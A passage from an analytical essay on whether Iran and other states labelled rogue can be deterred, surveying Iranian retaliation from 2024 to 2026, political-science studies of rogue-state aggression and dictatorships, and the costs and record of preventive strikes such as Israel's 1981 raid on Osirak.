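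Michael Singh of the Washington Institute thinks that some Iranian conduct shows no sign of weighing costs and benefits. He also asks what "rational" means when two people can want entirely different things. The 2011 plot to kill the Saudi ambassador in Washington is consistent with his doubt, but there are other possible explanations. The planners may have overestimated their chance of staying hidden, or a faction of the Guard may have acted without the leadership's full approval. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in January 2012 that some Iranian officials, probably including Khamenei, had become more willing to attack inside the United States in response to real or perceived American threats to the regime. In the same testimony, he repeated that Iran was weighing costs and benefits in its nuclear decisions. Both judgments can be true if Khamenei believed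 that the Americans meant to overthrow him.

Iran kept seeking revenge for Soleimani after its missile attack of 2020. In August 2022 American prosecutors charged a member of the Guard with trying to arrange the murder of John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, probably in retaliation for Soleimani's death. Iran's leaders had limited the missile attack, which the United States was certain to trace to them, while the Guard pursued a secret reprisal that it hoped to deny. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iran's leaders also avoided attacking Israel directly, leaving the fighting to Hezbollah, the Houthis and the Iraqi militias until April 2024, when Iran fired on Israel from its own territory for the first time.

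## How Iran acted under attack, 2024 to 2026

Iran and Israel attacked each other directly in April 2024, October 2024 and June 2025, and the United States and Israel have been at war with Iran since February 2026. The 2024 exchanges show how Iran's leaders responded when Israel killed their officers and allies. The June 2025 war shows how they treated the United States when a small reply might still end the fighting, and the 2026 war shows what the regime did after its enemies killed the supreme leader and called for its overthrow. These conflicts can't show whether Iran would attack first if it had a nuclear weapon, because it had none and was responding to an attack each time.

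### Two missile attacks on Israel

On 1 April 2024 an air strike that Iran blamed on Israel hit Iran's diplomatic mission in Damascus and killed several senior Revolutionary Guard officers. On the night of 13 April Iran retaliated against Israel directly. *Israel says Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles* (Federman and Gambrell, 2024) reports the Israeli military's count of 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. The military said it and its partners had intercepted 99 percent of them. The attack slightly damaged an air base and apparently wounded a seven-year-old girl. Al Majalla's *Lessons learned from Iran's drone barrage into Israel* counts four ballistic missiles that hit Nevatim air base and four that hit another base, so the military's interception figure may have been slightly high.

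Governments disagree about how much warning Iran gave before attacking Israel. In Al Arabiya's *Iran’s advance notice possibly mitigated escalation risks* (2024), Turkish, Jordanian and Iraqi officials said Iran had told them days beforehand, and Iran's foreign minister said it had also given the United States 72 hours' notice. A senior American official called this "absolutely not true". He said Iran sent a message through Swiss diplomats only after the attack had begun, suggesting that it would stop after this attack, and he suspected that Iran had invented the earlier notice to cover its embarrassment. According to USIP's *Iran’s Unprecedented Attack on Israel*, the American ambassador to the United Nations said Iran had intended "significant damage and death".

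Three governments confirmed the warning, so Iran probably did tell its neighbours. Iran also used drones that took hours to arrive, which gave Israel some notice. But Iran could not have known that nearly all its ballistic missiles would fail, and a single hit on a crowded barracks might have started the wider war it said it wanted to avoid. On 19 April Israel fired a few missiles at a radar guarding the Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran did not retaliate.

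The attack of 1 October 2024 was more dangerous. By then Israel had killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, while he was visiting Tehran, and Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in Beirut. Iran fired at least 180 missiles, all ballistic, some of which could reach Israel in 12 minutes, according to USIP's *Iran’s Missile Assault on Israel*. The missiles killed a Palestinian in the West Bank and lightly injured two Israelis. OPB's *How Iran’s missile strike on Israel appears to have hit some targets* (2024) describes videos of warheads landing around two air bases and near the headquarters of the Mossad intelligence agency in Tel Aviv.

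An Iranian official again claimed to have alerted Washington. The State Department's spokesman called that "absolutely false", according to JNS's *US State Department denies receiving forewarning of Iranian attack on Israel*, and the Pentagon's spokesman was not aware of any warning. This time no other government is known to have backed Iran's account. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Iran Update, October 1, 2024* that Iran probably meant to overwhelm Israel's defences and do serious damage.

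USIP interprets the October attack as an attempt to deter Israel from further strikes on Iran and its allies. On that view, Iran's leaders took a bigger risk because the smaller attack in April had not worked. Israel replied on 26 October by bombing air defences and missile factories. Iran promised to retaliate but had not done so by the time Israel attacked again the following June.

Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but they did not prevent either attack. Iran's leaders evidently expected that Israel would not use them in response to conventional missiles aimed mostly at military bases, and they were right. Anwar Sadat had made a similar judgement in 1973. The attacks are good evidence that a nuclear power cannot deter every conventional strike, but they do not suggest that Iran's leaders were willing to be destroyed.

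### The Twelve-Day War

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military leaders. ACLED, a group that monitors conflicts, reports in *Twelve days that shook the region* (2025) that Israel killed more than 30 senior commanders and at least 11 nuclear scientists. It cites human rights organisations that counted more than 1,100 dead in Iran, about 440 of them civilians. Iran fired more than 550 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed 28 people, according to AJC's *Iran raises death toll from war with Israel to more than 900* (2025).

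Iran treated the United States very differently. Iranian officials had warned that American involvement could lead to "all-out war", but on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. The next day Iran fired a small number of missiles at Al Udeid, a large American air base in Qatar. Trump called this "a very weak response" and thanked Iran for giving early notice, according to AP's *Trump says Iran warned US before missile strike on base in Qatar* (2025). He said Iran fired 14 missiles, while a Qatari spokesman's figures in Egypt Independent add up to 19, one of which landed in an empty part of the base. Nobody was hurt.

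CBS News' *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes on U.S. base* reports that diplomats described Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid as expected and calibrated. American and Qatari officials had met over the weekend to prepare for it. Hours after the missiles landed, Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid* compares the episode to Iran's limited reply to the killing of Soleimani in 2020.

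Iran also left the Strait of Hormuz open in June 2025 and did not attack the Gulf states' oil and gas industry, and Hezbollah stayed out of the war. Iran's leaders seem to have fought hardest against Israel, which was already bombing them heavily, and to have been careful with the United States, which could still make things much worse. Trump had warned that he would answer any retaliation with far greater force. Iran retaliated, but in a way that gave him an excuse not to carry out the threat.

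### The war that began with Khamenei's death

On 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian diplomats were still negotiating over the nuclear programme, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei and many other senior officials. Trump and Netanyahu called on Iranians to overthrow their government, so its surviving leaders knew that the enemy wanted to remove them.

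Iranian units began firing missiles and drones within hours, this time at much of the region as well as Israel. By 1 March they had attacked Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Many early targets were American radars and bases, but Iran also attacked Kuwait's international airport, Qatar's main gas complex and a large Saudi refinery. Saudi Arabia had closed its airspace to American and Israeli attackers, and its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, called Iran's strikes "cowardly". Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain later attacked Iran.

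Iran also began attacking ships. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Traffic there almost stopped at the start of March, with about 150 vessels stranded. An adviser to the Revolutionary Guard's commander threatened to burn any ship that tried to pass. The closure caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record.

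On 6 March Trump demanded unconditional surrender. A month later he threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges, and on 7 April he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran made a deal. That evening the two sides accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had negotiated. Trump had dropped his demand for surrender, and Iran had agreed to reopen the strait. Within hours Iran stopped traffic again because Israel was still bombing Lebanon. Talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports, but on 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely.

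On 17 June the presidents of both countries signed a memorandum intended to end the war and lift both blockades. It gave the two countries 60 days, which they could extend, to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear programme and relief from American sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. They soon set up four working groups in Switzerland to carry out the memorandum, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said in China Daily's *Iran, US peace talks advance with progress* (2026).

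The truce was already faltering by 25 June, when an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the strait. Several days of strikes and counterstrikes followed, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). On 28 June the United States and Iran agreed to stop their attacks, meet again and let ships through safely, an American official said in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. Iran attacked more commercial ships in early July, and the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July.

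The fighting since then has been less intense than in March but has spread. Iran's Houthi allies began an offensive in Yemen in September and attacked Saudi airports in October. On 9 November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported signs from Trump that diplomacy might prevent a new escalation. But in early December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, Iran claimed control of the strait, and maritime authorities had recorded five attacks on tankers in three days. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 6 December that diplomacy was still possible but that "there is no trust".

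Even limited fighting could escalate by accident. On 4 December an American aircraft mistakenly brought down an American F-16 near the strait, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). ABC News reports that Iranian drones and missiles had just threatened ships and American forces there. The pilot survived, but if he had died and Washington had at first blamed Iran, Trump might well have ordered a much larger attack.

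### Controlled escalation or recklessness

Many analysts think Iran has been trying to save the regime by making the war more damaging to its enemies. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the president of the Emirates, thinks Iran meant to make the Gulf states less willing to support the United States. Higher oil prices also put pressure on Trump before November's congressional elections, which his party lost heavily. Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group thinks the later attacks around Hormuz were meant to make the American blockade too expensive to maintain, while avoiding an all-out war.

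The best evidence for this interpretation is that Iran did more as the danger to the regime grew.

| | April 2024 | October 2024 | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Iran's enemies had done | Killed Guard officers in Syria | Killed allied leaders and a Guard general | Bombed Iran and killed its top commanders | Killed the supreme leader and called for the regime's overthrow |
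| Fired missiles at Israel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fired missiles at American bases | No | No | One base, with notice | Many bases |
| Attacked Gulf states' airports and energy industry | No | No | No | Yes |
| Closed the Strait of Hormuz | No | No | No | Yes |

Iran could have attacked Gulf oil facilities or shipping at any time in these years, but it did so on a large scale only when the regime's survival was at stake. Mearsheimer and Walt, and the CIA under Tenet, had expected Saddam Hussein to behave in much the same way.

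The comparison is imperfect because different people were in charge in 2026, when Khamenei was dead and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran had also prepared a decentralised defence in which local units could keep fighting after losing their commanders. Some of the attacks on neighbours may therefore reflect orders written before the war, or the choices of Guard officers, more than the leadership's judgement about how far to go.

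Critics of Iran see a government ready to damage the world economy and to attack countries that had tried to stay out of the war. The UN Security Council condemned its strikes on the Gulf states. The regime's strategy has also badly hurt ordinary Iranians. Iran's attacks helped make an enemy of the neighbouring Emirates, one of its largest trading partners and a major source of imports. In August the Emirates suspended all trade with Iran, and the rial fell to a record low of about two million to the dollar.

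Even if these criticisms are right, Iran's leaders may have been calculating. A government may coldly decide that its neighbours and its own people should suffer so that it can survive. As with Saddam and the Kims, the regime's cruelty is weak evidence that its leaders do not care about their own lives.

The attacks on shipping in June and July 2026 are harder to explain as a struggle for survival, because the memorandum had just promised to lift the blockade and negotiations over sanctions had begun. Azizi's explanation therefore fits the attacks later in the year better. Iran's leaders may have believed that the United States was about to break the agreement, which would be understandable after Iran had been attacked twice during negotiations. They may also have thought that their power over the strait would win them better terms.

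In August the analyst Trita Parsi argued that Tehran believed it had the military advantage and was openly considering going on the offensive. If he was right, the episode supports the view that leaders who want to survive may still grow bolder and misjudge their enemies. Iran's new confidence came from its power over shipping, not from a nuclear weapon, but Pollack had worried about the same kind of behaviour. After the ceasefire collapsed, Iran faced renewed American strikes and a blockade, which it almost certainly did not want.

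Iran's leaders have also held back in some ways. They accepted a ceasefire 39 days after their enemies killed Khamenei. Frank Rose, a former US official, cites American intelligence estimates suggesting that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles after months of bombing. A government seeking a glorious end would have had little reason to save so many, although Iran may have kept some only because it had lost the launchers to fire them. Iran has also threatened to cut undersea internet cables if full-scale war resumes, which suggests that it was saving that option.

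Iran has also not tested a nuclear weapon. In February 2026 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency that normal inspections had become impracticable, so the agency could no longer verify what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. At that point, the agency had found no evidence that Iran was building a bomb. Iran may have held back out of caution, or because it knew that an attempt would probably be discovered and bombed. Its leaders could still decide that the war has made a weapon worth the risk.

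### Why Iran could not deter its enemies

For decades Iran tried to prevent an attack by threatening to fire missiles, retaliate through Hezbollah, and close the Strait of Hormuz. Israel and the United States could be almost sure that Iran would retaliate, but events in 2024 gave them reason to think that retaliation would do them much less harm than Iran claimed.

Israel and its partners intercepted most of the missiles Iran fired in April and October 2024. In September, Israel killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders and destroyed much of its arsenal. USIP describes Hezbollah as the centrepiece of Iran's plan to keep war away from its own territory. Iran had also failed to detect Israel's April strike on the radar near Natanz, which suggested that Israeli forces could attack Iran without great losses. By then, Iran's enemies had tested the threats it relied on and found them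 weaker than expected.

Iran's restraint made later attacks harder to deter. In June 2025 Iran threatened all-out war, then launched only a small attack on one US base and gave notice beforehand. This was probably the safest choice at the time, because the fighting stopped within a day. But anyone in Washington considering another attack could reasonably conclude that Iran's leaders would back away from a war with the United States.

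If American planners expected another small reply in 2026, they overlooked how much the stakes had changed and misread Iran much as Saddam had misread the United States. Closing the strait was bound to damage Iran's own trade, so the threat had been hard to believe while the regime had a comfortable alternative. Iran's leaders had preferred to give way after the bombing of three nuclear sites, but they would not give way over their own overthrow.

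Iran's threats might have failed even if its enemies had believed them, because Iran's growing deterrent gave anyone who feared the "conventional shield" that Rubio described a reason to attack sooner. A weak state that is building a deterrent may therefore be in the most danger just before the deterrent is strong enough to protect it.

Iran may have become harder to attack since it closed the strait. Nawaf Obaid of King's College London thinks Iran's ability to retaliate precisely was one of several reasons Trump postponed further large strikes. The threat to shipping is more believable now that Iran has carried it out, and Americans know how much it hurts them. But the two sides were still exchanging fire in December, so at most Iran has deterred a return to the heaviest bombing.

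### Retaliation and first strikes

Retaliating after an attack is a different choice from starting a war. A leader whose enemies are already bombing his capital and calling for his overthrow may gain almost nothing by holding back, so even a cautious leader has reason to fight. He may also need to retaliate to make his later threats believable.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Iran's rulers are fanatics who would welcome destruction. Fanatics would certainly retaliate for a major attack, but a government that wanted to survive would probably retaliate too, perhaps 90 percent of the time. Seeing Iran retaliate should therefore raise the estimate only to about 11 percent.

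How Iran retaliates may reveal more. If a government that wanted to survive had a 50 percent chance of giving notice before striking an American base, and fanatics had a 10 percent chance, the notice Iran gave in June 2025 would lower the estimated probability that its leaders are fanatics from 10 percent to about 2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Iran's restraint is better evidence than its violence. The argument is much weaker against someone who believes the fanatics are patiently waiting for a bomb, because such fanatics would also have a reason to give notice.

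The American government disputes that Iran was only responding to attacks. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, described the 2026 campaign as part of a conflict that Iran had kept going since 1979, through its allies' attacks and its own missiles. He was defending a war that many lawyers consider illegal, but history partly supports him. Iran armed groups that attacked Israelis and Americans long before Israel or the United States bombed Iranian territory. That record shows a government willing to start fights when it can have others do the fighting and perhaps escape the blame. Iran would have neither advantage if it openly launched a nuclear attack.

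## Whether states labelled rogue start more conflicts

Judging whether Iraq, North Korea and Iran are unusually aggressive requires knowing how often other states threaten and attack one another, which histories of these three countries leave out. Political scientists make the comparison using the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which covers threats, displays and uses of force. Their results depend heavily on how they define "rogue".

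### The American list

Caprioli and Trumbore (2005), in *Rhetoric versus Reality*, tested the label as American officials used it. They took the states that policymakers had consistently called rogues since 1980, added others that met the officials' stated criteria, and compared them with all other states from 1980 to 2001. The rogues were no more likely than other states to become involved in militarised disputes, to take the first militarised action, or to use force first.

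Adding the extra states was a sensible precaution because critics had long complained that politics shaped the official list. A test of that list alone could not have ruled out that the criteria were sound but officials had applied them badly.

The result is also more surprising than it looks, because officials usually call a state a rogue after it has done something alarming, and some of that conduct should appear in the dispute records. The labelled states should therefore look somewhat more aggressive than others, even if the label were useless for predicting what they would do next.

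But the group was small, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Suppose there were seven rogue states and that other states start a dispute in 10 percent of years. Over 22 years, the seven would provide 154 annual observations. If they started disputes in 15 percent of years, a standard statistical test would miss the difference about half the time. Real data are less informative because one long quarrel can produce disputes in several consecutive years.

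A simple count of disputes also gives Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait the same weight as two seizures of fishing boats. The labelled states could have started an ordinary number of disputes, including some of the worst.

### Repression at home

Caprioli and Trumbore got a different answer when they defined rogue states by how governments treat their own people. Their first study, *Identifying 'Rogue' States and Testing their Interstate Conflict Behavior* (2003), combined measures of gender inequality, ethnic discrimination and state repression. It used logistic regression to estimate how several factors changed the probability that a state already in a dispute would use force first. They presented the study as adding to evidence that unequal and repressive states are more violent in disputes. A companion study looked only at discrimination against ethnic minorities. According to Trumbore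 (2008), in *Current Projects (Updated July 2010)*, states that discriminated more were more hostile in disputes and more likely to use force first.

In *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001*, Caprioli and Trumbore (2006) asked whether such states get into more disputes to begin with. They scored countries on ethnic and gender discrimination and on abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. States that scored badly were more likely than others to become involved in militarised disputes, including violent ones. The 2005 study covered the same years but found the opposite.

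The two definitions cover different sets of countries. Iran had the worst average score on the index and Sweden the best (Rotberg 2007, *Repressive, Aggressive, and Rogue Nation-States*), so Iran is a rogue by either definition. But such an index can also give bad scores to American allies that discriminate against women or minorities, and no official would have called those allies rogues. It also uses differences among many countries, so it can detect a weaker pattern than a comparison between a handful of states and everyone else.

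Caprioli and Trumbore's explanation draws on the theory that democracies rarely fight each other because governments bring their domestic habits to foreign policy. A ruler who settles arguments at home by force may do the same abroad. Dangerous neighbours may instead cause both kinds of violence, since a government that fears invasion may build a large army and use it against its own people. Also, a state counts as "involved" in a dispute even if it was the one attacked.

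Rotberg, who edited a book on repressive states to which Caprioli and Trumbore contributed, doubted that repression and aggression went together so regularly. He pointed out that nobody had accused Equatorial Guinea or Zimbabwe, two of the most repressive states in the book, of deliberately trying to destabilise their regions. But a few exceptions do not refute a claim about likelihood. Rotberg preferred to call a state a rogue only if it was both highly repressive and aggressive. Of the book's ten cases, only North Korea, Syria and Belarus met that definition. Belarus qualified because his measure of aggression also included trafficking in arms and drugs. Because the definition requires aggression, it cannot be used to test whether rogues are aggressive.

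Mitchell and Trumbore (2014), in *Rogue states and territorial disputes*, found the largest effect, with rogue status raising the chance of a territorial claim by as much as 500 percent. They used the domestic definition and two datasets of territorial claims to study "politically relevant" pairs of states, usually meaning neighbours or pairs that include a major power. The worse the potential challenger's score, the more likely it was to claim the other state's territory. Claims were also more likely when both states had bad scores.

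A 500 percent increase makes a new claim six times as likely, but the original chance may be small. If one pair in a thousand would ordinarily produce a new claim in a given year, the highest estimate would raise that to six in a thousand. A state can also maintain a claim without attacking. Spain has claimed Gibraltar for three centuries and has not tried to take it by force since the 1780s.

These studies give some support to the argument, made by the White House in 2002 and H. R. McMaster in 2017, that brutality at home is a warning about conduct abroad. They do not support the further claim that brutal rulers ignore threats, because a government might start many disputes and still back down whenever its opponent looked ready to fight.

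### Which dictators start fights

Jessica Weeks, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, studied who can punish dictators rather than how badly they behave. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), she divided dictatorships by whether other members of the elite could remove the leader and whether the leader was a civilian or a soldier. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, summarise and criticise her findings.

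| | Elites can remove the leader | Elites cannot easily remove the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian leader** | "Machine", such as the Soviet Union under Khrushchev | "Boss", such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein |
| **Military leader** | "Junta", such as Argentina in the early 1980s | "Strongman", such as Uganda under Idi Amin |

Weeks found that Bosses and Strongmen were significantly more likely than democracies to start militarised disputes, while Machines were no more likely to. Juntas also started more disputes than democracies and Machines. Bosses and Strongmen were more likely to lose the wars they fought, but also more likely to stay in power after losing.

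The last finding matters most for deterrence, because it suggests that an unaccountable dictator has less to fear from an ordinary defeat. Argentina's junta removed General Leopoldo Galtieri within days of its surrender in the Falklands in 1982. Saddam lost most of an army in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years. In the formula for the leader's gamble, defeat in a limited war was close to ruin for Galtieri but not for Saddam. Threatening such a leader's hold on power may therefore deter him when threatening to defeat his army does not. This explains some reckless behaviour without assuming that the ruler is irrational or enjoys risk.

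It may also help explain Caprioli and Trumbore's 2005 result, since the American list mixed different kinds of government. Saddam was a Boss, and Reiter says elites place no significant restraint on North Korea's leader. He suggests a nuclear-armed Iran would be less threatening if Iran is a Machine. But Iran is hard to classify. A body of senior clerics can legally dismiss the supreme leader but has never done so, and the Revolutionary Guard has great power of its own.

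The Guard's position illustrates an objection from Downes. Weeks assumes that civilian elites hold a civilian leader to account, but he may also have to worry about his generals, who could push him into a fight or start one without his clear approval. Downes's examples are imperial Japan, Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, and Egypt in 1967. Another contributor, Hein Goemans, objects that the theory looks at one state at a time and leaves out what its opponent does. That is a serious gap for understanding deterrence, since a Boss who faces a strong, determined enemy might start fewer fights than a Machine that faces a weak one. Alex Weisiger adds that the Persian Gulf monarchies do not fit Weeks's categories well, and that communist ideology might explain some of her findings.

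### Former rebels and their reputations

A leader's past may also help predict how he will act. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) collected data on the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Former rebels and leaders who had served in a regular army without seeing combat were more likely than other leaders to start militarised disputes.

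Horowitz and Stam suggest two reasons for the rebels' record. The first is that people who choose rebellion probably accept more risk than most, since rebellion usually fails and those who fail often go to prison or die. The second is that the few who win power have learned that force works. The second reason is a problem for deterrence even if the first is wrong, because a leader who has beaten long odds once may overrate his chances the next time.

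Rebel experience is too common among leaders to identify the few who might be undeterrable. In most decades, between a fifth and a third of the world's leaders had some. Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung were former guerrillas, which fits the American picture of rogue leaders, but Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un inherited their positions. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister who ordered the attack on the Osirak reactor, had led an armed underground group against British rule in Palestine.

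The rogue label does seem to affect how other governments treat a state. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, studied countries that, between 1945 and 2000, could enrich uranium or separate plutonium but had not openly tested a bomb. The same plants can produce fuel for power stations or material for weapons, so outsiders have to guess what a government wants. He paired each country with its neighbours and with the major powers, then looked at which countries became targets of militarised disputes.

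In the raw comparison, countries led by former rebels were three times as likely to be targets. The difference shrank to 67 percent after Fuhrmann adjusted for distance, military strength, type of government, earlier disputes and other factors. The adjustment included how many disputes the country itself had started in the previous five years, so its recent aggression is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Steps that ought to reassure outsiders, such as ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had no significant effect on whether a country became a target.

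Fuhrmann concludes that governments judge nuclear intentions partly by who the leader is. He infers these perceptions from disputes, many of which had no obvious connection to nuclear plants. When he counted only attacks on nuclear programmes and serious plans for them, he had just 40 cases outside the Second World War, each covering one pair of states in one year. His original rules for choosing cases excluded 21 of them, and under those rules the effect of rebel experience was not significant. It became significant once he restored Israel's plans to bomb Pakistan's plants, and remained so when he added other cases, including American plans to attack China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994. The main effect also disappeared among states that were already rivals. Such states, including the United States and North Korea, or Israel and Iran, already have reasons for suspicion besides a leader's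 background.

If Fuhrmann is right, a leader with a violent past may face more threats regardless of his intentions. That could make him more cautious, or it could convince him that his enemies will attack anyway, the belief that made Saddam so hard to deter in 1990.

### What a count of disputes can miss

The American list covers states that the United States has worked especially hard to deter. American troops were in South Korea throughout the period that Caprioli and Trumbore studied, and American aircraft patrolled much of Iraq's airspace for the last ten years of that period. Suppose a rogue ruler would start a dispute in 20 percent of years if nobody opposed him, and threats reduce this to 10 percent. His record would match that of an ordinary ruler who starts disputes in 10 percent of years without being threatened. A finding that rogue states behave like other states therefore cannot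 show that they would still do so if the United States did less to deter them.

That counts against the claim that these states are harmless, but it counts more against the claim that they cannot be deterred, because in this example the threats are working. A defender of the Bush doctrine would do better to argue that an average can obscure the occasional disastrous gamble.

Dispute records can also make a ruler look more aggressive even when threats restrained him. Saddam backed down as soon as the United States responded to his move towards Kuwait in October 1994, but the move still counts as starting a dispute because it was a display of force.

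A count of direct clashes also leaves out much of what earned these states the rogue label, such as attacks by proxies like the groups that Iran has armed. The studies of nuclear emboldenment have the same gap.

The figures are least informative about nuclear weapons. Most of these data end in 2001, and by then no state on the usual American lists had tested one. Counts of border clashes and naval incidents also cannot be used to estimate how likely a ruler with a bomb would be to use it despite the threat of retaliation.

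## Whether preventive attack follows if deterrence is doubtful

The Bush administration treated doubt about deterrence as a reason to attack first. But preventive attacks can fail too, so a government that doubts deterrence still has to ask whether an attack would leave it safer.

### What else the argument needs

The earlier inequality, *r*·*D* > *K*, assumed that a war would remove the danger completely. Suppose instead that some chance of a nuclear attack, *r*′, remains afterwards because the target rebuilds its programme or had hidden part of it. Suppose also that the war provokes the target into doing some harm, *H*, that it would not otherwise have done. Attacking is then better than waiting only if

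(*r* − *r*′)·*D* > *K* + *H*.

Suppose the war does 1 unit of harm and a nuclear attack does 100. If the war reduces the chance of a nuclear attack from 5 percent to zero and provokes no further harm, it prevents an expected 5 units of harm and causes 1. If it reduces the chance only to 3 percent and provokes 1 more unit of harm, it prevents an expected 2 units and causes 2, which is no better than waiting. If it makes the ruler so determined to get a bomb that *r*′ is larger than *r*, it is worse than waiting, however little harm the war itself does.

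An attacker can reduce *r* only if it knows where the programme is. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) points out that American and allied aircraft had limited success against Iraq's nuclear plants in the 1991 Gulf War because their planners did not know which plants existed or where they were. UN inspectors found and dismantled most of the programme after the war.

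Even a successful air strike usually only delays a nuclear programme, because the surviving scientists can rebuild it. The delay needed to justify an attack depends on how dangerous the ruler would be with a bomb. For example, if a failure of deterrence would do 100 times as much harm as the war, and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the war must delay the bomb by six months to prevent as much expected harm as it causes. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, the delay must be ten years.

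A preventive attack also must not provoke the act it is meant to prevent. A ruler who holds back his chemical weapons in order to stay in power no longer has that reason once an army is coming to overthrow him, as the CIA warned about Saddam in October 2002. The weapons are then worth using even if they have only a slim chance of stopping the invaders. An invasion is therefore safest when the ruler has no such weapons, but that is also when the threat is most distant and the evidence for it is usually weakest.

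A limited air strike leaves the ruler in power with something to lose, and the attacker then relies on deterrence to prevent retaliation, as Victor Cha argued about North Korea. A limited strike is therefore a much worse plan if the ruler does not respond to threats.

The ruler must also believe the strike is limited. In Fortune's *U.S. intel assessment Iran regime change was unlikely* (2026), U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the war with Iran is not aimed at regime change, while Trump says he would like to see it. Iran's surviving leaders had little reason to believe Hegseth, because the opening strikes had killed Ali Khamenei.

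### Osirak, 1981

Advocates of preventive attack cite Israel's raid on Osirak more than any other case. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished French-built reactor outside Baghdad in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian (Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing". Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's bomb by up to fifteen years. Kenneth Pollack made the more modest claim that the delay was just long enough, because Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991 and inspectors kept it from getting one afterwards.

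*Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) argues that the raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor achieved very little. A plutonium bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium. Iraq's scientists thought the reactor could make about 2 kilograms a year, while outside estimates ranged from the CIA's 1 kilogram to Israel's 8. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there every day, and if they had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

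Reiter's confidence in inspection is reasonable for a reactor full of foreign technicians, but less so for Iraq as a whole, where international inspectors missed a large secret weapons programme in the 1980s.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, to trace how Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme began. She found that Iraq's pursuit of a bomb was "both directionless and disorganized" before the raid on Osirak. She concluded that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite great inefficiency, Iraq was almost able to build a bomb by 1991.

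In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned two years earlier, and told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with". According to Reiter, the nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that Iraq could learn to deceive the inspectors. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants.

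Jafar Dhia Jafar wrote in his memoir that Iraq's quest for nuclear weapons began with Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). He came to run the weapons programme, so he had an interest in presenting it as self-defence. But Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid. In a captured recording from March 1979, he talks of asking the Soviet Union for one. The raid probably turned his vague ambition into an organised effort.

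Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, replies that Iraq still had no bomb by 1991. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it never mastered. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was harder. But Reiter notes that Iraqi scientists had also not worked out how to detonate a bomb or make one small enough for a missile, so Iraq would probably have had no weapon in 1991 even with plenty of plutonium.

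In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraq did not reach that point because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to admit inspectors. Israel could not have counted on any of these events in 1981. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes Israel's 1981 raid as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

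### Syria, 2007

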